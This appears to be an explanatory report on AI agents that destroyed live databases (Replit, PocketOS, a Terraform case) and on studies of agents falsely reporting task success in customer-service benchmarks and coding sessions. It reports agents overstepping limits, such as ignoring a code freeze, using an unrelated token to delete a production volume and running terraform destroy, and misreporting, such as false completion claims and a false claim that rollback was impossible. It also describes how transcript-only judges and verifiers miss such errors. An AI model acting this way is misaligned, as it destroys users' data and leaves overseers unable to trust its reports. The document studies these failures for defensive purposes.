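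This request was clear about what the agent must not do, but an assumption about the database went unchecked. SaaStr writes that the agent got empty results from some queries and then ran destructive commands. SaaStr had thought that the development and live versions of the app used separate databases, but they shared one, so commands run during development could reach the live data. It is unclear whether the agent's plan relied on the same mistaken assumption.

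A *scope check*, looking up what a command will affect before running it, would have exposed the problem. The agent needed to look up which database it was connected to and whether the live app used it. But a check run by the agent helps only if the agent stops when the result is bad, and this agent had already ignored a direct order to change nothing. Having other software run the check and refuse the command would have been safer. SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

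Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had deleted the database, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted live data. The agent also wrote, falsely, that a *rollback*, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's beginner documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, so a user could have looked this up.

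Reports differ slightly on who recovered the data. Fortune writes that Lemkin did it manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin's own post is the most direct evidence, and it fits both accounts if he started the rollback himself using Replit's feature.

The agent exaggerated the damage rather than falsely reporting success, but this kind of error can also cause harm. SaaStr writes that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

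Masad said that Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database, which has its own recovery tools. A rollback would therefore no longer bring back live data as it did in Lemkin's case, so it is worth checking any claim about recovery against the current documentation.

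### PocketOS: a test task that reached live data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

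The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token (a key that lets software give Railway commands) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to send Railway a single request containing the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID.

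The volume ID is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the volume holds test data or live data. This volume held the live database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds. The agent did not do a scope check, which would have meant looking up the volume's environment and comparing it with staging.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

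Sources disagree about what happened to the backups. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the request had deleted both. He quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data again. He says Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the customer's own backups only looked unavailable after the deletion. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery.

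Later reports support the claim that the data was recovered. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane said in an update that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that recovery took two days. But an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still describes deleted backups, significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time since the deletion, not the length of the outage.

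### A course database and an old state file

Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (March 2026) describes a loss from late February. He had Anthropic's Claude Code manage his servers through Terraform, a program that keeps a "state file" listing everything it controls. After he changed computers without moving that file, Terraform started creating duplicates of existing servers.

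Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates and later pointed it to an archive containing the old state file. Claude put the old file in place and ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the file. That included his live course platform, with a database table of 1,943,200 student answers. Reading Terraform's list of planned deletions would have exposed the mistake. The hosting company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), restored the database a day later.

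### What the confessions can show

The agents' apologies attracted much of the attention. Crane treats the PocketOS apology as strong evidence, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not verified this, and had violated every principle it had been given.

An agent's confession is another generated account of what it did. Like the explanations Eftekharizadeh studied, it does not necessarily draw on whatever produced the original choice. The user's question also influences the reply, because an apology is a likely response to an angry user who has just lost a database.

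Some claims in a confession can be checked. The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and the trajectory will show whether it ran such a check. It also wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, which the messages can confirm. But "I guessed" is a claim about how the model arrived at the command, and the tool records aren't enough to verify it.

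The confession was also imprecise about the rules. The main rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent arguably violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. A developer who believes the confession might conclude that the model disobeyed an adequate rule, and miss that the rule needs to cover more.

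Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. People who make a terrible mistake often say they panicked, so the phrase is common in the text that models learn from, and the agent's use of it doesn't establish that anything like panic caused the deletion. The high score is also hard to defend, since Lemkin could restore the data.

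The Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether it is useful to ask an agent why it did something. One argued that the agent can only act out how a person might answer. Another found the answers useful because a model can read a long trajectory much faster than a person and may notice, for instance, that it never received the output of a failed command. A third suggested giving a model an invented history and asking it to explain the actions in it, and predicted that the model would make up reasons. This suggestion wasn't a controlled experiment, but it explains why a fluent answer is weak evidence.

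The first two positions can be reconciled. An agent's confession can help someone find the relevant part of the trajectory, as long as they then read that part themselves. It is much less reliable as an explanation of why the agent acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* likewise advises skepticism about the details because some come from the chatbot.

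Repeating the task many times in a disposable copy of the system, with one thing changed, would give better evidence about the cause. If the agent deleted the volume less often when the word "production" appeared beside the volume's ID, the missing label probably contributed. Neither Crane nor Railway reports running such a test.

### Were permissions and backups the real problem?

Many people who have studied these incidents blame the surrounding systems more than the model's guess. They argue that an agent will sometimes guess wrong, so a wrong guess should not be able to destroy a business's records. Crane largely agrees, despite the title of his post. He blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems that carry out the agent's commands have to enforce the limits.

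Railway's response supports this argument. Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions requested by software and to the deletion of backups. With that delay in place, Crane could have undone the deletion even if the agent had made the same guess.

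Crane also wants Railway, before deleting anything, to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, because an agent that can send a delete request could also send an ordinary confirmation. Delaying the deletion avoids this problem, but somebody has to notice it in time.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted, so each one has full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's design made the broadest option the easiest to choose. Workspace, project and environment limits control where a token works, but Crane also wants to limit which operations it allows. A token for managing the live site's web addresses has to work on the live site, so even if it had been limited to that environment, it might still have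 been able to delete the live volume.

The Daily WTF criticizes PocketOS more harshly. It explains that Cursor asks a person to approve every action taken through outside tools such as Railway's, unless the user has put the tool on a list of exceptions. It argues that people turn such protections off and see no consequences until something goes wrong.

Grigorev blames himself for his loss. He had let Claude run Terraform without reviewing its plans, and he had rejected its advice to keep two projects separate because combining them saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than blocking every dangerous command. In his case, for example, Claude had been deleting the duplicates with a different tool and switched to `terraform destroy` when it decided that it couldn't finish that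 way.

Companies that sell AI tools have an interest in blaming failures on something other than those tools. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an AWS outage that followed changes made by Amazon's own coding agent. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error". An internal Amazon document about a separate series of outages at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. "User error" may be a fair description, but it doesn't rule out a mistake by the agent as well.

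Permissions have an advantage over better judgment by the model because they work whatever the agent's reason for acting, so nobody needs to know whether its confession is accurate. But an agent has to be able to change something to be useful. Gupta wanted Gemini to move his files, so sensible permissions would have allowed it. For changes an agent is allowed to make, the remaining protections are checking the state and being able to undo the changes. Even Abdelwahab, who is defending Railway's design, points out that the PocketOS agent decided on its own that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

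Vanlightly argues that recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage. If an agent is wrong about where the files are, its attempt to restore them may do more harm. He recommends keeping a log of each operation, old versions of the data, and backups that the agent can read but not change.

Backups saved the data in the Replit, PocketOS and course cases, but each owner at first had good reason to think that no recent copy was left. The agent had told Lemkin so, and Crane was relying on Railway's documentation. Grigorev could find no snapshots (saved copies of the database) in his AWS account, though AWS later found one that he couldn't see.

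Grigorev had also assumed that his automatic backups would survive if the database was deleted, and he had never fully tested restoring one. Now a program builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query to confirm that the data is readable.

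## Customer-service agents that announce changes they never made

Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev could see that their data was gone. But if a customer-service agent falsely announces a refund, the customer may not find out until the money fails to arrive. Researchers study this problem by letting agents work in simulated companies, where a program can read the database after each conversation.

### Scoring the database

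*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of customer service at an airline, an online shop and a phone company. One language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's records, so it can, for example, look up a reservation and cancel it.

For airline and retail tasks, a program compares the final database with the one the task's author expected. An agent that announces a cancellation fails if the reservation is still there. An agent that makes an extra change also fails, because the comparison covers the whole database. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that a run passes only if the agent has also given the customer all the essential information, such as a flight time.

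In telecom tasks, the customer typically has a phone problem. Like the agent, the customer has tools, 15 for reading the phone's status and 15 for changing it. The scoring program checks conditions such as whether the phone has service.

According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Venmo and Gmail, and has 750 tasks with hand-written tests that check the final database. These tests combine postconditions with a state diff. They compare the databases from before and after the run to verify that all the expected changes happened and no unexpected ones did, according to *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026).

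*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests how well these verifiers catch mistakes added to correct runs. In one task, the agent has to request money on the payment app Venmo from three coworkers who haven't paid for a work dinner. A run that sends the last request twice still passes. The tests match new requests to the expected ones by receiver, so the duplicate also matches, and no test counts the requests.

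AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out work or entered a wrong value. Abrich also repeated the last step in 16 types of task. The repeat changed the data in five of them, and the tests caught three of those and missed two. Adding one test that counts new records to each of those two fixed the problem.

Agents also make this mistake on their own. Of the AppWorld runs published in 2024, 249 created a payment request, and 29 of those sent the same request twice. In six of those 29 runs, the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 failed, though mostly because of other errors. Abrich also cites an audit in which another researcher, Sun, planted harmful changes in correct final databases. τ²-bench's scoring program caught all the planted changes in its sample.

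### 616 false successes

Advani collected 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. A program sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. It counted 616 as false successes because the message claimed completion with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been". It counted 753 as honest failures because the message contained phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human colleague. The other 361 were ambiguous because the message contained both kinds of wording or neither.

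| Business | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | As a share of all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

When an agent claimed to have finished an airline or retail task, it had failed at least about 12% of the time. About 600 failed runs ended with such a claim, and 4,538 runs succeeded. The 12% figure assumes that every successful run also ended with a claim of completion. If some ended differently, for instance with a justified refusal, the share is higher.

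The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model: 13% for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A model with a high share may still make few false claims if it rarely fails. Qwen's long reasoning didn't prevent false successes, and Advani found that it tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without checks of whether it had.

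The label "false success" is slightly imprecise, because the program did not check each announcement against the database. Suppose an agent cancels a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel, then tells the customer it has done so. The run fails because the final database is wrong, and it counts as a false success because the last message claims completion, even though the agent did cancel the reservation. Some of the 616 agents may therefore have announced changes that they made but shouldn't have. People who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the program's labels in 91.5% of cases.

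The agent's claim is easier to identify in AppWorld, because the agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. Advani used the runs from 2024, with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek Coder, but excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" whenever they ended a task. The other two designs recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) it was "success". They wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false.

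Many of these agents read records repeatedly, then reported success without changing anything. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

That 71% figure shouldn't be applied to current agents. Only 1,277 of the 8,190 runs from 2024 passed, across all four designs, so many runs had failures that could be misreported. By 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original tasks on which *AppWorld-UL* is based.

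### Judges that read only the transcript

A company can't score real conversations the way a benchmark does, because nobody has written down what the database should contain after each one. Many companies use an LLM to judge the transcript instead. Advani tested five LLM judges on a mix of false successes and real ones. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani turned into a suspicion score for each run.

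The results are *AUROC* values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three real successes score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a false success and a real one, the false success has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

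None of the judges got close to that:

| Judge | Whole transcript | Without the agent's last message | Without any of the agent's messages | Whole transcript plus the expected actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
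| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |

Giving the judges a checklist or telling them to go through the conversation step by step didn't help much either.

Part of the problem is that confident closing messages mislead the judges. Among failed runs, three of the judges gave lower failure scores to runs that ended confidently than to runs that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good judge would have scored both groups high, since all the runs had failed. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages to sound confident and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

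The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still performed close to chance when they saw none of the agent's messages. They may also have struggled to work out what the final database should contain, which requires applying the company's policy to the tool results. Unlike some judges of desktop work, none of them could query the database.

The judges in this test are no longer the newest models, but newer ones also have trouble with this kind of task. Abrich cites the AgentHorizon benchmark, in which the best judge, GPT-5.5, identified the mistake in only 24% of 232 runs with bad side effects.

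### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers on labeled runs. These classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in a transcript, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn which are typical of false successes. One had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. It takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

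Unlike the judges, the classifier had learned from labeled examples. Its task may also have been easier than it looks, because Advani had selected the false successes by their wording but not the real ones. Phrases such as "has been" were therefore bound to be more common among the false ones. Advani tested for this by removing the 30 most useful terms, which barely changed the result. Training on everything except the last message also worked nearly as well. So the classifier wasn't relying only on the phrases used for labeling, although the test without the 30 terms allowed the same tasks to appear in both training and test data.

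A company might have people review the 10% of runs that the classifier rates most suspicious. Advani reports that this would catch 72% of the false successes, and that half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. If 70 out of 1,000 runs were false successes, the classifier would flag 100 runs, catching about 50 of the false successes and missing about 20.

The best judge found only 13% at the same flag rate, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. The share of false successes in a test set can be worked out from the published figures:

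share of false successes = flag rate × share of flags that are right / share of false successes found

For the classifier, this gives a false-success rate of 10% × 50% / 72%, or about 7%. The judge's flags were right 58% of the time, which gives 10% × 58% / 13%, or about 45%. So the two methods were scored on very different mixes of runs. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix, and the classifier is still well ahead on it, at 0.83 to the judge's 0.64.

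The AppWorld comparison is less informative. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but the test set contained only failed runs, some with a false claim of success and some with an honest report. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

A classifier trained on airline conversations also doesn't work well on retail ones, or the reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.69. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new business raised one version's AUROC to 0.83. Someone has to produce those labels by comparing real conversations with the database. Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose runs for review, and checking the records directly when mistakes would be serious.

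### Does it help if the customer can see the result?

In telecom, where customers could look at their phones, false successes made up only 3% of failures. Advani suggests that a second party who can check the system might discourage false claims. If the agent says the data connection works and the customer can see that it doesn't, the customer will object and the conversation will continue.

This is plausible, but the telecom tasks differ from the others in several other ways:

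- Customers make many of the changes themselves, so the agent has fewer changes of its own to announce.
- The phrases that Advani's program searched for include several about refunds, orders and reservations, which rarely come up in a conversation about a phone.
- A telecom run isn't scored on the whole database, so an unneeded change is less likely to turn an accurate announcement into a "false success".
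- The simulated telecom customers are more reliable. Barres and colleagues found errors in 16% of their conversations, compared with 40% for the older retail customers.

There were also only 15 false successes in telecom. Advani treats the suggestion as a hypothesis for these reasons.

A better test would keep the same tasks but remove the customer. τ²-bench has a mode that does this by giving the agent all the tools, including the customer's. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) ran two models in this mode in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. GPT-4.1 called "done" on 63 of the 114 telecom tasks when the task had failed, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. In one run, the agent measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second and called "done", although the task required at least 200.

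That fits Advani's suggestion, since agents working alone often stopped too early. But agents send "done" to end a run, and may not mean that the phone works. Advani's data also came from other models, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much difference the customer made.

The task can also be harder when the customer has to carry out some of the steps. Barres and colleagues found that success rates fell by around 20 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of using all the tools themselves.

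### Progress reports during the task

Advani's study covers what agents say at the end of a conversation. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents can also report correctly during one. They added an instruction to the telecom tasks requiring agents to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: the agent needs information, it is ready to act, it has changed something but isn't finished, or the task is complete.

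A program found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulation and reading the resulting state. The state can't show whether an agent still needs information or is ready to act, so either of those tags counted as correct before the first change.

Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of tasks almost never added the tag. The table gives the percentage of correct tags for the other seven.

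| Model | Before the first change | Partway through | After completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 6 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 12 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 | 16 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96 | 54 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 74 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 48 |

The two newest OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, often wrapped their replies in an extra layer of formatting. The table's figures for them include tags inside that layer. Software that checked only for a plain tag at the end of the message would have found no valid reports from Astra.

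The first five models in the table did worst partway through. Of their wrong but readable tags at that point, 82% to 90% were for a stage that was already over. For example, an agent might change a setting and still report that it was ready to begin. The other 10% to 18% marked the task as complete when it wasn't, which is the more dangerous mistake for a customer. Wrong tags didn't always mean that the work went badly, since both tags partway through one successful GPT-5.5 run were wrong.

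Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra scored lowest after completion. So did Claude Opus 5, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, with 95% partway through and 64% after completion. When these three models were wrong at that point, they always named an earlier stage. On ordinary repairs, Astra never used the "complete" tag before the customer had said the problem was solved. It also never used the tag after transferring a customer to a human colleague, even when the transfer was the correct outcome.

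Wang and colleagues suggest that these models may take "complete" to mean that the customer's problem is solved. If so, their late tags are a fairly sensible precaution, because the customer's confirmation works like a read-back. However, the evidence for this reading is indirect, because a program identified these confirmations from keywords.

### Scripted tests of the same reports

When a model omits a tag or uses the wrong one in a natural conversation, it is hard to tell whether it misjudged the task or neglected the instruction. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues wrote StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. They fixed the text of the conversation up to each test point and set the correct tag before the model replied.

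In one example, a user wants to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and notify the participants. The model has moved the meeting but hasn't notified anyone. It should use a tag to report that it has made a change but isn't finished. It can fail by sending the notifications before reporting, leaving out the tag, formatting it badly, or choosing the wrong one.

Six of the seven models in the main test reported more accurately when the task was finished than before, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-35B, which was right 98% of the time when the task was finished and 3% of the time when one step remained. GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference.

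The errors differed from those in telecom. Models mostly left out the tag or went ahead with the next action, and seldom chose a wrong tag. Telling them the true stage generally didn't close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't have been the main problem in these tasks. A reminder just before the reply helped by at most 9 points. Claude Opus 5 often reported completion late in telecom but was right 99% of the time at the finished point here, so a model's weakness in one setting may not appear in another.

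In one of the scripted experiments, the researchers took away a tool that the model needed and told it that another system was responsible for the unfinished step. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models. The researchers made both changes at once, so this result alone doesn't show which mattered more. A customer-service agent may face a similar situation when the refund it promised depends on another department.

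These reports matter because software often acts on them. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 frameworks for building agents and found that in 13, the model's output normally determines whether the agent continues or stops. Some check for a particular phrase or a call to a "finish" tool, and others stop when a reply contains no tool call. OpenHands, a system for coding agents, does the latter and records the run as "finished". Its log can therefore wrongly show a task as finished even if the model never claimed to be done.

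The rule for when an agent stops seems to affect how many tasks it completes. In a test with eight models, agents that had to write a tag to stop had a completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents that stopped when they made no tool call. False reports of completion ended only 1.6% of the runs with tags, while missing tags ended 22.7%. The agents that had to write tags also had extra instructions, which may have contributed to the difference.

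### A correct database after a bad conversation

An agent can also leave the database in the correct state and still mislead the customer or break the company's rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this *corrupt success* in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench, then had GPT-5 judge every transcript. A success counted as clean only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

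| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed cleanly | Airline: passed | Airline: passed cleanly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

By this standard, 27% to 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the business. Mistral passed more retail tasks than Kimi, but passed fewer of them cleanly.

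In one airline case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human representative with a summary that described her as a Gold member. The run passed because the agent had looked up the profile and changed nothing in the database. Comparing the summary with the tool result exposes the error, and researchers also check coding agents' work reports this way. The representative had no obvious reason to make that comparison and might have paid her compensation based on the summary.

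In another case, Kimi rebooked a customer on the right flights but told him that one of them left at 5 p.m., when it left at 11 p.m. The customer could have spent six hours waiting at the airport. Checking the stored reservation alone would not have caught the error, because the reservation was correct.

The judge did better here than Advani's judges had. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. The judge had the policy and the task's expected result, and many of the errors were contradictions within the transcript. But checking only the flagged runs can't show how many corrupt successes the judge missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own conversations, and it had the best results of the models tested.

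Any single violation disqualifies a run, so the overall figures mix serious violations with minor ones. In one run, Mistral charged a customer $209 after agreeing on $69, which counts the same as misstating a baggage allowance.

Cao and colleagues also found a task in which the expected final state of the database was questionable. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered her a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The run passed because the database was unchanged. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the task's author had not considered that she might buy another ticket.

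## Coding agents' work reports compared with their records

Real software projects, like real customer conversations, rarely come with a written description of the correct end state. But the software around a coding agent can record the agent's commands and their results, so researchers can compare the agent's work report with what it did.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. GPT-5.4 found 16,118 and classified them. Two experts read 200 of the episodes and judged 93% genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Only violations of an explicit constraint (38%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (27%) were more common.

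One developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all 10 parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became rarer relative to the number of messages developers sent, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. This doesn't mean that developers ran into more false reports than before. The growth in share is also uncertain, because it was not statistically significant within code-editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Part of the growth is probably due to command-line sessions becoming more common in the later months, since inaccurate self-reports account for 27% of episodes on the command line and 20% in editors.

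The study counts only the false reports that a developer noticed and objected to, so it misses any that nobody checked.

### Two samples of work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents' work reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. Their data comes from a collection of developers' messages, agents' replies, tool calls, tool results and code changes, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The developers work on public projects and chose to share their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Agents may behave differently on a company's private code.

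Yang and colleagues drew two separate samples from this collection. To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they started with 1,221 of Tang's episodes and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. This gave them 395 claims. They classified 339 and left out the other 56 because they couldn't determine the state of the work from the records.

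Every case in that sample contains an error, so the sample can't show how common errors are. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 other sessions and took one work report from each where they could. After removing unsuitable reports, they had 435. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

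A claim counted as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went identifiably beyond what they established. The fact that an agent hadn't run a test was not enough on its own.

Stricter definitions give lower rates. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared the builders' final reports with their records. They counted only claims of completion that the records contradicted, and found them in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on improved ones. Anthropic searched 886 internal uses for clear problems and found work falsely reported as done or verified in 16.

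In all nine false reports in *AgentSWE*, the agent claimed that the work was complete. When agents admitted partial failure, their reports never contradicted the records. The numbers are small, but an agent's admission of failure appears more reliable than its claim of success.

### Four kinds of false claims

Yang and colleagues sorted the 339 admitted claims into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one.

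| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", though some controls on the page still lack the requested dropdown |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items, when the folder holds 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | One audio function caused the silence, though no test had isolated it |
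| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix is "already on that PR", though the pull request was merged before the fix existed |

In one of the three forms of overstated success, the agent had left out part of the work or missed some remaining errors (110 claims). In another, the software failed under a condition that the claim covered (71 claims). For example, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The new default had no effect because the page explicitly requested 100 results each time.

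In the remaining 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally in the real program, but it hung there on the next attempt.

The 69.3% figure is based on errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users can easily notice a feature that doesn't work but may never notice a wrong explanation of why something broke, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims.

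### Three reports that mixed real work with false claims

In one case, a user's server reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that "This ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every piece of SQL, the language used for database commands, because each piece began with a comment. An invented example shows how this can happen:

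```sql
-- Store saved checkpoints
CREATE TABLE checkpoints (id INTEGER);
```

The two dashes mark a comment. A routine that skips any piece of text starting with them also skips the command on the next line. The record of the agent's edits supports the claim that it added the calls, but the routine's code contradicts the claim that this would create the tables. Listing the tables after running the routine would have exposed the problem before the user restarted the server.

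Another agent was updating a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed (uploaded) the result and reported "Done." But the pull request came from a *fork*, a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main project. The test output is evidence that the tests passed, and the push output confirms that an upload took place, but neither shows that the upload reached the pull request.

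The pull request's latest commit, or saved version of the code, settles the question, and it hadn't changed. The user became suspicious because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried a different branch name, which didn't help. It then found the right repository, pushed the changes there and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the new commit.

A third agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new build had not started. The push record is evidence that the fix was in the repository, and the deployment record is evidence that the previous version was healthy, but no record supports the claim that the fix was live. Comparing the commit in the deployment result with the one the agent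 had just pushed would have exposed the error.

### Doing the task and reporting it faithfully

The tests did pass and the service was healthy, so an evaluation based only on those checks would have counted both tasks as successes. Yang and colleagues argue that doing a task and reporting it faithfully are separate properties, and that developers should check each one.

The agent that miscounted the to-do items had correctly created and saved four new files. With the six that already existed, ten were now pending, but the agent reported 14. The wrong number was also in a status file, where a later agent could have relied on it.

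An agent can also report unfinished work accurately. For the plugin that hung, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that it had started with a stand-in for the real program, and that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". From that report, the user learns the test result and what to try next.

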